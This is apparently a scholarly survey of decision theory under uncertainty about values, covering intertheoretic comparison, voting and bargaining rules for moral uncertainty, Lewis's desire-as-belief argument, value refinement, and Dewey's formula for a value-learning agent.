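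This method is demanding because she must compare how a perfect treatment would feel to a person with one set of priorities with how it would feel to a person with another, and she must be able to rank every gamble over such pairs. Houlding suggests describing the candidates in helpful terms, such as "bananas are just as nice as my favourite food", but concedes that the task becomes difficult or impossible when θ has many values. An agent that could place every pair directly would also have no use for candidate functions, since it would already know the preferences the theory treats as uncertain. Houlding's shortcut avoids this by requiring only two judgements per candidate. An agent that can't make even those could give up the requirement that it can rank everything, but it would then sometimes have no answer about what to choose.

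### Moral theories as candidates

Philosophers have met the same difficulty with moral uncertainty. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, assume that each moral theory $T_i$ gives an option a degree of "choiceworthiness", the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Where theories are comparable, the three philosophers recommend the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

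$$EC(a) = \sum_i P(T_i)\,CW_i(a).$$

This is the same average as in adaptive utility, with moral theories in place of tastes. Its main attraction is that it allows hedging. In one example, Susan thinks chimpanzees' welfare is equally likely to matter a good deal or not at all. Her first option is permissible if their welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. Her second is the reverse, and her third is slightly wrong either way. The average favours the third, although Susan is certain it is not the best option.

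MacAskill and colleagues believe that many theories can be compared, but they give an example where the obvious yardstick breaks. A drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each. A utilitarian adds up years of life. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to people who have had less, might add up the square roots of lifetimes instead. The two theories agree that saving both women is twice as good as saving one, so we might let one life saved count for the same amount in each. If the women are 16, saving one of them is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. If they are 64, it is worth 9 and √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 16.5 in the second. (The book has 18, having rounded 0.54 to 0.5.)

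Even with a common unit, a theory with enormous stakes can dominate the average. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, mention a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Someone who gives this theory a one in a thousand chance of being true, and whose car kills five thousand insects a year, would have to count a year of driving as being as bad as five human deaths. Ordinary expected utility has a similar weakness, since a tiny chance of a vast prize can outweigh everything else. In the moral case, though, the size of the stakes depends on how we scale one theory against another, so a scaling error can make a theory with ordinary stakes dominate the average.

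### Equal range and equal variance

For theories that cannot be compared, MacAskill and colleagues want a scale that gives each theory "equal say", so that its influence depends only on its probability. The philosopher Ted Lockhart had proposed giving all theories the same range of value in each decision. They object that this favours theories that sort acts into two classes. Suppose Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible act is saving ten billion lives and the worst is forcing ten billion people into lives of agony. She puts the remaining 1% in a theory that divides acts into permitted and forbidden and forbids every lie. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. If the two theories have equal ranges across all possible decisions, a lie on the second theory is as bad as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony on the first.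 Sophie should then tell the truth, even if her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001%.

Equal variance does better here. It divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, which gives every theory the same variance. If two theories have the same range, a theory that puts all its options at the two ends has a larger standard deviation than one that puts most options near the middle, so its scores are shrunk more.

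Two formal arguments support giving every theory equal variance, both drawing on proofs by Owen Cotton-Barratt. The first treats a theory's scores for $n$ options as the coordinates of a point in $n$-dimensional space. Theories that score all options alike have no influence on the decision, and they form a straight line through that space. Any other theory's distance from the line is proportional to its standard deviation, so theories with equal variance are equally far from having no influence. The second argument starts from complete uncertainty about how the agent will divide its confidence among theories. If the probability of one theory then increases by a tiny amount, the agent's choices will on average become slightly better by that theory's standard. Equal variance is the only scaling that makes this gain the same for every theory.

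Both arguments depend on the premise that theories should have equal influence. As Andrew Sepielli pointed out against Lockhart, we owe fairness to people, so it is not unjust to give a theory little weight in a decision that is trivial according to that theory. MacAskill and colleagues agree, so they use equal variance only when there is no fact about how the stakes compare.

Variance also depends on how we count the options. Take their example of four options with these scores:

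| Option | T₁ | T₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

Both columns have a variance of 54. An agent that is 61% confident in T₂ should choose D, which averages 13.4 against 13.1 for A. Suppose D is then listed twice because there are two ways of doing it, with no difference that matters. The variances become 59.2 and 66.2. Making them equal again requires shrinking T₂ by about 5%, after which the agent should choose A, which averages 12.8 against 12.7 for D.

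MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a size. The two versions of D share the size of the original, so the variance doesn't change. This solves the problem of splitting, but the agent now has to decide how large each option is, which neither theory specifies. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on the Alignment Forum, faces the same difficulty with utility functions over histories. A large number of very improbable histories should not determine the scale, so the agent needs to weight histories by probability. But those probabilities depend on what the agent will do, which depends on the scale.

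### Reading the scale from an overall ranking

*Uncertain Values* (Riedener 2021) begins with what a comparison between theories could mean. Even within one theory, the claim that saving Edward is 3.7 times as good as saving Charlotte is unclear until someone explains it, for instance by saying that saving ten people like Edward is as good as saving thirty-seven like Charlotte. No such explanation is readily available for comparisons between theories, and several philosophers have concluded that these comparisons are meaningless.

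*An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (Riedener 2020) derives comparisons between theories of value from the agent's overall ranking of options under uncertainty about those theories. Its theorem assumes that this ranking and every candidate theory satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. It also assumes a Pareto condition, which in its usual form requires that an option be better overall if it is better on some theories and at least as good on all the others. The overall ranking then has an expected utility representation that is unique in the relevant sense, and this representation determines how the theories compare.

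For example, Raphael has one painkiller. He can give it to Martha, who has a mild headache, or to a donkey called Baldwin, who is in much more pain. One theory favours Martha because she is human, a second favours Baldwin, and Raphael thinks the two theories are equally likely. To say that the difference in value between the two acts is greater on the second theory than on the first means that it is better overall for him to treat Baldwin.

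This gives comparisons a clear meaning and bases them on axioms that many people find reasonable. It is less helpful to someone who has no idea whom to treat and wants a comparison to decide, because two people could accept all the axioms, hold the same probabilities and still trade the theories off at different rates. But the axioms require each person to use the same rate in every case, so a judgement in an easy case can guide them in a hard one.

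### Votes and bargains

Some rules need no exchange rate at all. Newberry and Ord test several of them on Kira, who is ordering dinner and divides her confidence among four views:

| View | Confidence | Permissible dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates counts too | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals counts | 10% | Lentil curry |
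| Eating pork is forbidden | 20% | Linguine or curry |

If Kira follows her most probable theory, she orders the pork pie. This rule depends on how she divides up theories. Someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism, but splits that evenly over ten versions at 9% each, would follow a rival theory with a probability of 10%. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible avoids that problem, and Kira would order the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. But this rule doesn't account for how much is at stake, which for the first view is only some pleasure at dinner. Newberry and Ord think that averaging would plausibly favour the curry.

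MacAskill and colleagues recommend a voting method, the Borda rule, for theories that rank options without saying how far apart they are. For each theory, an option earns one point for every option ranked below it, multiplied by the theory's probability in percent. In their example, Jason is hiring one of three applicants and has 30% confidence in the ranking A, B, C, 30% in B, C, A and 40% in C, A, B. C wins with 110 points, while A gets 100 and B gets 90. If A then withdraws, B beats C by 60 to 40, although nothing about B or C has changed. Scaling theories to equal variance can produce the same kind of reversal if the agent calculates variance over only the available options. MacAskill and colleagues still tentatively prefer using only those options, because nobody can survey all conceivable ones.

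Bostrom (2009) suggested a moral parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and called the idea a kind of metaphor. In Newberry and Ord's more definite version, the delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. A delegation with little at stake in Kira's dinner can trade its votes for support on a question it cares about more. This lets stakes affect the result without a common unit, because each delegation compares only its own gains and losses.

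Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, study such a parliament using bargaining theory. The best-known bargaining solution, John Nash's, maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. In Houlding's example, suppose that failure to agree leaves each candidate function with its worst score. Option d₁ then gives the two functions gains of 0 and 1, and d₂ gives them gains of 2 and 0, so both products are zero. A fair coin toss between the options gives expected gains of 1 and 0.5. Their product, 0.5, is the highest possible, so the coin toss is the solution. Tripling the second function triples every product, so the solution stays the same.

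The rule is immune to scale, but it makes the agent violate the independence condition: the agent considers d₁ and d₂ equally good, yet strictly prefers tossing a coin between them to taking either. The rule also cannot account for whether d₁ matters much more under θ₂ than d₂ does under θ₁, which was the reason for hedging.

Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, raises a more damaging objection. Rules that avoid comparisons, including the Borda rule and equal variance, can prescribe a series of choices that is worse in expectation according to every theory the agent takes seriously. For example, an agent might think θ₁ and θ₂ equally likely, and know that tomorrow's evidence will make one of them 60% likely. It will then receive an offer that gains 1 unit under the likelier candidate and loses 10 under the other. An agent that follows the likelier candidate always accepts.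 If θ₁ is correct, the evidence favours θ₁ six times in ten, so the expected result on its scale is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. The same holds for θ₂. Always refusing would be better under both candidates, however their units compare. An agent that uses equal variance also always accepts if it recalculates the variance for each choice between accepting and refusing.

An agent with a fixed exchange rate avoids this trap. If one unit under θ₂ is worth $k$ units under θ₁, the agent accepts the first kind of offer only when $k$ is below 0.15 and the second only when $k$ is above 6.7, so it never accepts both. This is true even if the rate is arbitrary, as long as the agent never changes it.

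### Probability and scale

In Houlding's example, tripling the function for θ₂ has the same effect on the agent's choice as raising the probability of θ₂ from 0.5 to 0.75. With the original scores and the higher probability, d₁ averages 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25 and d₂ averages 1, exactly half the 2.5 and 2 that tripling gives. An observer who sees the agent choose d₁ therefore cannot tell whether it thinks θ₂ is likely or thinks a great deal is at stake if θ₂ is correct.

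Economists and statisticians know this problem from state-dependent utility, where the value of a prize depends on which state of the world occurs. Houlding gives the example of a racegoer who would rather win £100 on Red Rum than on Desert Orchid because she is fonder of Red Rum. If she backs Red Rum at poor odds, she may think the horse will win, or she may just enjoy winning on it more. In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane examined how far this undermines attempts to derive a person's probabilities from her preferences. The standard derivations make those probabilities unique by assuming that prizes have the same value in every state. Applied to candidate utility functions, that assumption would assume away the problem, because the candidates differ in the value they give to outcomes.

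Watching the agent learn does not help either. Write $k_\theta$ for the scale of each candidate. The value of a policy π is then

$$V(\pi) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,k_\theta \sum_h P(h\mid\theta,\pi)\,u(h\mid\theta).$$

The probability and scale of a candidate utility function affect the agent's ranking of policies only through their product. If we halve one, double the other and renormalise the probabilities, the ranking stays the same, even for policies that gather evidence and respond to it. A designer who sets both a prior over utility functions and a scale for each is therefore making a single choice of products as far as the agent's behaviour is concerned.

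An agent's actual choices are not enough to separate its probabilities from its utilities. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler and colleagues (1983) derive both together. They ask what the agent would prefer if the states had different, hypothetical probabilities, and require its actual preferences to be consistent with the answers. Houlding's gambles over outcomes and tastes serve a similar purpose.

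Sometimes a weaker assumption is enough. The woman at the counter is unsure whether she likes bananas, but she knows how much she prefers an apple to going without lunch. If the strength of that preference is the same whether or not she likes bananas, it can serve as the common unit, and her probabilities then have a definite meaning. This assumption is easy to accept when the candidate utility functions differ only about one fruit, but if they differ about nearly everything, as rival moral theories often do, there may be no preference that can serve as the unit.

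## Whether beliefs about value behave like beliefs about fact

An agent whose candidate utility functions share a scale can average over them much as a farmer averages over weather forecasts. The case for going further, and treating uncertainty about value like uncertainty about fact in every respect, has five premises:

1. An agent can give a probability to a claim about value, such as "bananas are better for me than apples", just as it can to a claim about the weather.
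2. It revises these probabilities by conditioning on evidence, as Bayes' theorem requires.
3. Its beliefs about value and its beliefs about facts together determine how much it wants each thing.
4. It never expects free evidence about value to make it worse off.
5. It should act on the resulting averages, whichever kind of uncertainty they reflect.

If all five are true, the value parameter θ is one more unknown quantity and needs no separate theory. Adaptive utility assumes all five. But the philosopher David Lewis argued that an agent cannot both revise its beliefs by conditioning and want each thing exactly as much as it believes that thing to be good. Other philosophers deny that people should act on averages over moral views.

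### Acts, facts and values as propositions

Lewis's argument uses a version of decision theory that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. The more familiar version, due to Leonard Savage, distinguishes states, consequences and acts. As Bradley explains, states are the facts on which the outcome of acting depends, consequences are the things the agent cares about, and acts are functions from states to consequences. Savage also requires that the agent's act does not causally affect the state, and that a consequence is equally desirable in every state.

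Jeffrey replaced all three with propositions, such as "I take the bus", "the traffic is heavy" and "I arrive late". The agent has a probability $P$ and a desirability $V$ for each. The desirability of a proposition $A$ is an average over the ways $A$ could come true:

$$V(A) = \sum_i P(S_i\mid A)\,V(A \wedge S_i),$$

where the $S_i$ are possibilities of which exactly one is true. For the traveller deciding whether to take the bus, the formula gives the same result as before, but it also covers things that nobody chooses. On the usual reading, $V(A)$ measures how welcome the news would be that $A$ is true, so the traveller can have a desirability for light traffic as well as for taking the bus.

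Bolker proved that an agent acts as if it had such a $P$ and $V$ when its preferences among propositions meet a few conditions. The distinctive condition, averaging, requires that if $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true, "A or B" ranks between them. However, Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that several pairs of functions can represent the same agent equally well, and that the pairs can differ in their probabilities as well as their desirabilities.

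The theory suits value uncertainty because "it would be good if the dam went ahead" can be a proposition like any other, with a probability that changes as evidence comes in.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

*Desire as belief II* (Lewis, 1999), which simplifies an argument Lewis published in 1988, defends David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. On that view, our actions "serve our values according to our credences", or degrees of belief. Lewis's opponent thinks that believing something is good can be enough to make a rational person want it. A value learner is roughly the kind of agent this opponent describes, since what it wants follows from its beliefs about which utility function is correct.

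Lewis gave the opposing view a precise form. Write $A^\circ$ for the proposition that $A$ is good, suppose that things are either good or not, and measure desirability from 0 to 1. The desire-as-belief thesis is then

$$V(A) = P(A^\circ) \quad\text{for every } A.$$

Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, sets out the argument step by step. Suppose the agent learns that $A$ is true. Jeffrey's formula for $V(A)$ uses only probabilities conditional on $A$, and conditioning on $A$ a second time leaves these unchanged. As long as the agent values complete outcomes as it did before, $V(A)$ therefore stays the same, a property known as Invariance. The thesis must hold both before and after the agent learns $A$, so

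$$P(A^\circ) = V(A) = V_{\text{after}}(A) = P(A^\circ\mid A).$$

The credence that $A$ is good must be independent of whether $A$ is true. This independence must hold in every belief state a rational agent could reach, but ordinary conditioning breaks it.

Suppose a resident thinks a proposed dam has a 50% chance of going ahead and a 50% chance of being a good idea, and she treats the two questions as independent. She then learns only that at least one of the two is true, from a source she trusts completely.

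| | At first | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead, good idea | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Goes ahead, bad idea | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Does not go ahead, good idea | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Does not go ahead, bad idea | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Credence that it is a good idea** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **The same, given that it goes ahead** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Her credence that the dam is a good idea has risen to 2/3, but her credence given that it goes ahead is still 1/2. The dam's going ahead already implied the news, so the news rules out none of the ways in which that could happen, and her desire for the dam, $V(A)$, also stays at 1/2. Her desire no longer matches her credence that the dam is a good idea, so the thesis, which was true of her before she heard the news, is now false of her.

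The news in this example is peculiar, but *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) uses a more natural kind. Suppose the resident becomes convinced that the council never builds a good dam. That rules out the first row of the table instead of the fourth. Her credence that the dam is a good idea falls to 1/3, and her credence that it is a good idea given that it goes ahead falls to zero. Hearing that work has started would now be purely bad news, even though she still thinks the dam might be a good idea.

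Lewis concluded that desire as belief has to go, because giving up conditioning would be worse.

### Desire as expected goodness

The simplest repair changes what desire has to match. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness. Let $G_g$ be the proposition that the world is good to degree $g$. Then

$$V(A) = \sum_g g\,P(G_g\mid A).$$

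Both sides now depend on probabilities given $A$, so the resident's news about the dam no longer drives them apart.

The two theses give different results in one of Houlding's examples, a cake shop whose owner is good at guessing what customers will like. Suppose a customer thinks she is equally likely to prefer carrot cake or sponge cake, but would be 80% confident that she prefers carrot cake if she saw it on the counter. Her favourite is worth 1 to her and the other cake nothing. The news that the shop has carrot cake is then worth 0.8 to her. Equating her desire with her present credence that carrot cake is better for her would give 0.5 instead.

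In terms of θ, the formula becomes

$$V(A) = \sum_\theta P(\theta\mid A)\,V(A\wedge\theta).$$

If $A$ is one of the agent's own acts, and its acts are not evidence about θ, then $P(\theta\mid A) = P(\theta)$ and we get the same averages as in adaptive utility. Lewis's argument is therefore compatible with adaptive utility, but it rules out an agent that keeps a separate credence in "A is good" for each $A$ and uses those credences as its utilities.

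Broome's version also allows for degrees of goodness, which the original thesis cannot. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), by Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson, shows why this matters with an example in which two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. We are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, and equally certain about Bob. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one. If desires were credences, our credence that it would be good to save both would have to be nearly 2. To keep it at or below 1, we would have to be at most 50% confident that saving Ann would be good. With six friends, the limit for each would be one in six. The paper also derives Broome's formula from Jeffrey's, assuming only that propositions about levels of goodness exist.

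Lewis did not try to refute the two-level form of this thesis. According to Campbell's *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (2017), he treated it as unproblematic but too strong, since it implies that rational people with the same prior beliefs and the same evidence would all want the same things. That is a bold claim about humans, but it is close to what the designer intends for an artificial agent that is meant to learn one particular person's utility function. However, *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* (2015) proves that the thesis can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Since the formula follows from Jeffrey's, that result gives reason to doubt either the added conditions or the assumption that there are fixed propositions about goodness.

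One could try to save the original equation by reading $A^\circ$ as whatever proposition always has the probability $P(G\mid A)$, where $G$ is the proposition that something good happens. Campbell argues that anyone who accepts desire as belief is committed to this reading, and that the independence Lewis attacks then holds automatically. But Lewis argued in 1976 that no fixed proposition can keep matching a conditional probability as beliefs change. Campbell replies that this result is controversial. Broome's formula does not need such a proposition.

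### What the other replies cost a learner

Several other replies keep closer to the original thesis, and most of them give up something that an agent learning its utility function needs.

Bradley and Stefánsson deny Invariance. Jeffrey set the desirability of a tautology, a proposition that is true whatever happens, at zero because learning it is no news, so $P(B)V(B) + P(\neg B)V(\neg B) = 0$ for any $B$. Suppose that surviving the day is 100 units better than dying. If survival has probability 0.5, its desirability is 50 and that of dying is −50. At probability 0.99, they are 1 and −99, and once survival is certain, its desirability is zero. Learning that $B$ is true therefore changes how desirable it is, contrary to Invariance, and Lewis's derivation fails.

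In this example, though, the gap stays at 100 units. Only the zero point moves, and an agent's choices do not depend on where the zero is. Bradley and Stefánsson themselves attribute the variation to how the numbers represent desirability, not to any change in which worlds are better. The candidate functions of adaptive utility give complete outcomes fixed scores, and Invariance holds on a fixed scale. So this reply may defend Lewis's opponents in metaethics against his argument, but it doesn't restore the simple thesis for a value learner.

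Another way to block the derivation is to measure desire by what a thing would cause. We can suppose in two ways that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy. If he in fact didn't, somebody else did, but if he hadn't, Kennedy would probably have lived. Jeffrey's formula uses the first kind of supposition and causal decision theory uses the second. Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek pointed out in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) that learning $A$ can change the causal measure of $A$. Williams shows that the problem returns on some common formulations of causal decision theory. For example, the two kinds of supposition give the same probabilities for an agent that is certain how its acts affect the world. Williams thinks that a formulation that does escape the argument has other faults.

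Hájek and Pettit let the meaning of "good" vary with the speaker's state of mind. On the subjectivist theory that G. E. Moore described, "it is good that the dam goes ahead" means "I approve of the dam's going ahead". When the speaker's attitudes change, the sentence expresses a different proposition, which can keep her credence matched to her desire. Lewis thought this victory too easy, and Hájek and Pettit answer that it is still a victory. But their approach creates a serious problem for an agent learning its own utility function. Someone investigating whether a bridge is safe has one fixed question to answer. If the content of "this is the correct utility function" shifts every time the agent learns something, its earlier evidence may not bear on its current question.

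Bradley and List keep all three of the original equation, Invariance and conditioning. They treat each possible world as a pair of a factual state and an evaluative state, and multiply the probabilities of the two to get the probability of the world. Evidence about facts therefore never changes beliefs about value. Their result does not extend to propositions that mix fact and value, such as "the dam goes ahead, or it is a good idea, or both".

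For a value learner, this reply has the most serious drawback. If facts and values are independent, factual events such as tasting a banana or hearing one's principal complain cannot teach the agent anything about θ. Bradley and List identify three claims that cannot all be true: that desire for $A$ always equals the belief that $A$ is good, that learning $A$ never changes the desire for it, and that facts and values are sometimes correlated. They do not claim that the third is false, and an agent that learns its values from experience must accept it.

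Because of such correlations, an agent can have preferences about which utility function is correct. For example, someone who is slow over 100 metres but good at the high jump will prefer that the correct standard of athleticism favours jumpers. These preferences become important once the agent can influence what it learns.

### Splitting an act into finer ones

Good's theorem shows that free evidence about the world never lowers expected utility. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) set out to prove something similar for reflection on one's own values. In their opening example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and at first see only two options, fighting over it or dividing it. When they think about what dividing it could involve, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have everything they want.

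The two philosophers call this step refinement. The agent takes an act $A$ that it had treated as a single option and distinguishes two ways of doing it, $A \wedge B_1$ and $A \wedge B_2$. This is easy to describe in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, where acts are propositions and every proposition can be split further. Before refining, the agent does not know the utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$ that it will give to the finer acts, or the probability $q$ that $A$ would have taken the first form, but it has beliefs about them.

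These beliefs must satisfy what London and Mohseni call the refinement reflection principle:

$$U_0(A) = E\big[q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2\big].$$

The agent's present utility for $A$ must equal the utility it expects to give $A$ after thinking more carefully. Goldstein's rule is the counterpart for belief, and requires a present probability to equal the expected later one. Someone who is sure that a closer look will make a holiday seem worse should already think less of it.

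The theorem concerns the act that currently looks best. If the reflection principle holds, $q$ is strictly between 0 and 1, and there is some chance that the two finer acts differ in utility, then refining that act for free has a strictly positive expected gain. The proof is short. The larger of two numbers is never less than an average of them, and it is greater whenever they differ and both have some weight:

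$$E\big[\max(u_1,u_2)\big] > E\big[q\,u_1+(1-q)\,u_2\big] = U_0(A).$$

Suppose a coach tour to the coast is worth 6 to a woman and a day at home is worth 5. The driver will toss a coin to decide between the beach and the cliffs. If she finds that one is worth 8 to her and the other 4, and she can choose between them, she will have a day worth 8, an expected gain of 2 over leaving the choice to the coin.

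In general, the agent gains at least the difference in value between the two finer acts, multiplied by the probability that the unrefined act would have taken the worse form. The result is strict where Good's is not because evidence has value only if it could change the agent's choice, whereas here the agent replaces a lottery between two acts with the better one. Refining an act that isn't currently the best may gain nothing. If the woman splits her day at home into one version worth 5.5 and another worth 4.5, for example, she will still go to the coast.

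### Finer choices and better knowledge

Refinement combines finer choice with learning, and the coach tour example lets us separate them. The company could give the woman a finer choice by letting her pick the destination. She could also learn how much she would enjoy each place. The table shows what each is worth to her, given that she can always spend the day at home, which she values at 5.

| Her situation | Finer choice only | Learning only | Both |
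|---|---|---|---|
| She knows that the beach is worth 8 and the cliffs 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One is worth 8 and the other 4, and she has no idea which | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both are worth 8 or both are worth 4, with equal probability | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row she has nothing to learn, and the whole gain comes from being able to choose. London and Mohseni's conditions still hold there. They describe one condition as uncertainty about the results of refinement, but formally it requires only a positive probability that the finer acts differ in utility, and she meets that requirement even though she already knows both utilities. In the second row she gains only if she has both the choice and the knowledge. The third row falls outside their theorem because the two finer acts never differ in utility. The gain of 0.5 there is an ordinary case of Good's theorem, since she stays at home if she learns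 that the coast is worth 4.

The theorem is therefore mainly about the value of having finer options. London and Mohseni acknowledge the parallel with option value in a note, and they write that refinement adds finer choice, not a predictable change in average value. But they also present the result as a guarantee for learning about one's values, which is more than it establishes. Learning helps when the agent doesn't yet know which of the finer acts is better, but what it learns need not be about value. For example, the woman in the second row might know her tastes perfectly and need only to learn the temperature of the sea.

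The gain also depends on how the agent would have carried out the unrefined act. If the woman drives herself, she may well notice on arrival which place looks nicer. Suppose she would pick the better one nine times in ten without any planning. The trip is then worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6, and refining it in advance adds only 0.4.

Where reflection does bring learning about value, the theorem depends heavily on the reflection principle, because it compares utilities that the agent assigns after reflecting with one that she assigned before. If reflection had changed what she cares about, a higher utility afterwards would not show that she is better off by her original standard. London and Mohseni exclude such cases and consider only changes that make an agent's existing commitments more precise. But neither the reflection principle nor Goldstein's rule is enough by itself to distinguish discovering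 what one values from changing it.

### When to stop refining

Reflection takes time, so London and Mohseni also consider an agent that loses a fixed amount $c$ with each refinement. They assume that the expected gains $\Delta_0, \Delta_1, \Delta_2, \dots$ shrink steadily towards zero. The agent should then keep refining as long as the next gain is at least $c$. If the gains are 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and $c$ is 0.6, the agent should refine twice, for a net gain of 3 − 1.2 = 1.8.

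An agent that follows the rule considers only the next refinement, which is safe only under the assumption that gains shrink. Suppose the first refinement is worth 0.1 but makes possible a second one worth 3. The agent would make neither and miss a net gain of 1.9. Moral and personal reflection may often be like this, because a distinction can seem useless until one sees what it makes possible.

### Conflicts that a finer choice removes

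Refining an option into more specific ones can sometimes let an agent choose without putting its values on a common scale. Suppose telling a friend an unwelcome truth scores 8 for honesty and 5 for kindness, while lying scores 2 and 6. Neither option is clearly better without an exchange rate between honesty and kindness. But the agent could tell her the truth in person, which scores 9 and 7, or by text message, which scores 7 and 3. Telling her in person beats lying on both values, so the agent doesn't need an exchange rate to choose between them.

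London and Mohseni prove that refinement resolves such a dilemma with positive probability. However, they assume that the agent assigns some probability to a whole region of cases in which one finer act is best in every respect, which is very nearly the conclusion. The practical advice to look for a better version of each option before trying to weigh the values against each other is still sound, and it takes little effort to follow.

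London and Mohseni reach similar results for conflicts between two people. If the arborist and the baker cut the orange in half, each gets only half of what they want, but if they divide it by parts, each gets all of it. London and Mohseni prove that both parties to a symmetric bargain expect to gain from refining it, provided there is some chance that they care about its parts to different degrees. They also show that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, if one player refines an act, the best equilibrium for the two players together improves on average. Their statement of this result excludes only payoff changes that are perfectly opposed, but the proof assumes that the changes are not negatively correlated at all. That is a considerable restriction for opponents, and they accept that the result does not apply to games like chess and poker. In the orange story,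 too, the gain comes from a new way of dividing the fruit, since the baker presumably wanted the rind all along.

### Whether moral uncertainty should guide action

Even if beliefs about value can have probabilities and respond to evidence, it doesn't follow that people should act on them as they act on beliefs about facts. The dispute over this concerns morality in particular. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli calls the view that we should treat moral uncertainty more or less as we treat factual uncertainty "moral uncertaintism". MacAskill and colleagues hold this view, and their rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness.

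Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, rejects the view. In her opening case, B is 90% sure that an act is required, though failing to do it would be only a minor wrong, and B thinks there is a 10% chance that the act is deeply wrong. If we count the minor wrong as 1 and the deep wrong as $w$, refraining has an expected wrongness of 0.9 and acting has an expected wrongness of 0.1$w$. An agent that minimises expected wrongness therefore refrains whenever $w$ is greater than 9, even though it is 90% sure that it ought to act.

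The same reasoning is uncontroversial for facts. A doctor who thinks a drug has a 90% chance of curing a patient's mild rash and a 10% chance of killing the patient should not prescribe it. We would think so even if the drug turned out to be harmless. Harman denies that B's case is parallel. She thinks B should do what morality actually requires, whatever B believes.

She argues that if what people should do depended on their moral beliefs, people who acted on a false moral view would be blameless. But she thinks they are not blameless, so what they should do doesn't depend on their moral beliefs. If a nurse gives a patient poison from a bottle that someone else mislabelled, her mistake excuses her. Most of us would not say the same of a man who beats his servant because he sincerely believes he has the right to.

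That contrast is hard to dismiss, but it bears on how we should judge people after they act. An agent that doesn't know what morality requires cannot follow the instruction to do it, just as the doctor cannot follow the instruction to prescribe whatever will work. Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, replies that a rule for moral uncertainty can specify a person's "best try" at doing what she has objective reason to do. Harman regards this weaker version as uninteresting, but it is the interesting one for anyone who wants a decision procedure. It also need not excuse the man who beats his servant. A defender can insist that the man's probabilities be supported by his evidence, which may not support his confidence in his own rights.

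Brian Weatherson objects that anyone who follows a rule for moral uncertainty must be motivated by the wish to do the right thing as such, which he considers a bad motive. A good friend visits you in hospital because she cares about you, while someone who visits only because it maximises expected rightness seems to care about the wrong thing. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, replies that such rules do not require this motive, that the motive is not bad, and that a person's motives do not settle whether the rule is correct. The last reply seems the strongest, because people can follow a correct rule for unattractive reasons.

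Neither objection has much force outside morality. Nobody thinks the woman at the lunch counter is to blame for misjudging her taste in fruit, or that if she would like the banana, she ought to choose it regardless of her evidence. An agent that is unsure what its principal wants is uncertain about a fact, namely what another person wants, even though that fact determines the agent's utility function. If Harman is right, beliefs about moral theories don't behave like beliefs about fact, but beliefs about tastes and other people's wishes still may.

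Sepielli also discusses a worry about regress. Someone who is unsure whether Harman is right seems to need a further rule for handling that uncertainty, and then perhaps another for uncertainty about that rule. But people can be just as unsure how to choose when only the facts are unknown. Those drawn to both choices in the Allais paradox may doubt whether to maximise expected utility at all, so the regress gives no reason to treat moral beliefs differently from factual ones.

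## Agents that infer a utility function from their history

If what another person wants is a fact, a designer can write a program that learns that person's wishes while it runs, without having to specify them in advance. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) gives a general recipe for such a value learner.

### The formula and the loop

The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, $m$. After a history $h$, it picks the action

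$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{h_m} P_1(h_m\mid h,a)\sum_u P_2(u\mid h_m)\,u(h_m).$$

Here $h_m$ is a complete history of $m$ steps that begins with $h$ and continues with the action $a$, and $P_1$ is the probability of that history. Because a complete history includes the agent's later actions, $P_1$ has to include a forecast of the agent's own behaviour. Each $u$ is a candidate utility function, and $u(h_m)$ is the score it gives to the complete history. $P_2$ is the evidence rule, which gives the probability that $u$ is correct given $h_m$. The inner sum averages the score of one possible history over the candidates, and the outer sum averages the result over possible histories.

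The agent takes the best action, observes what happens and adds both to its history. The longer history changes the forecast and the probabilities of the candidate utility functions, so the agent repeats the calculation with one fewer step left.

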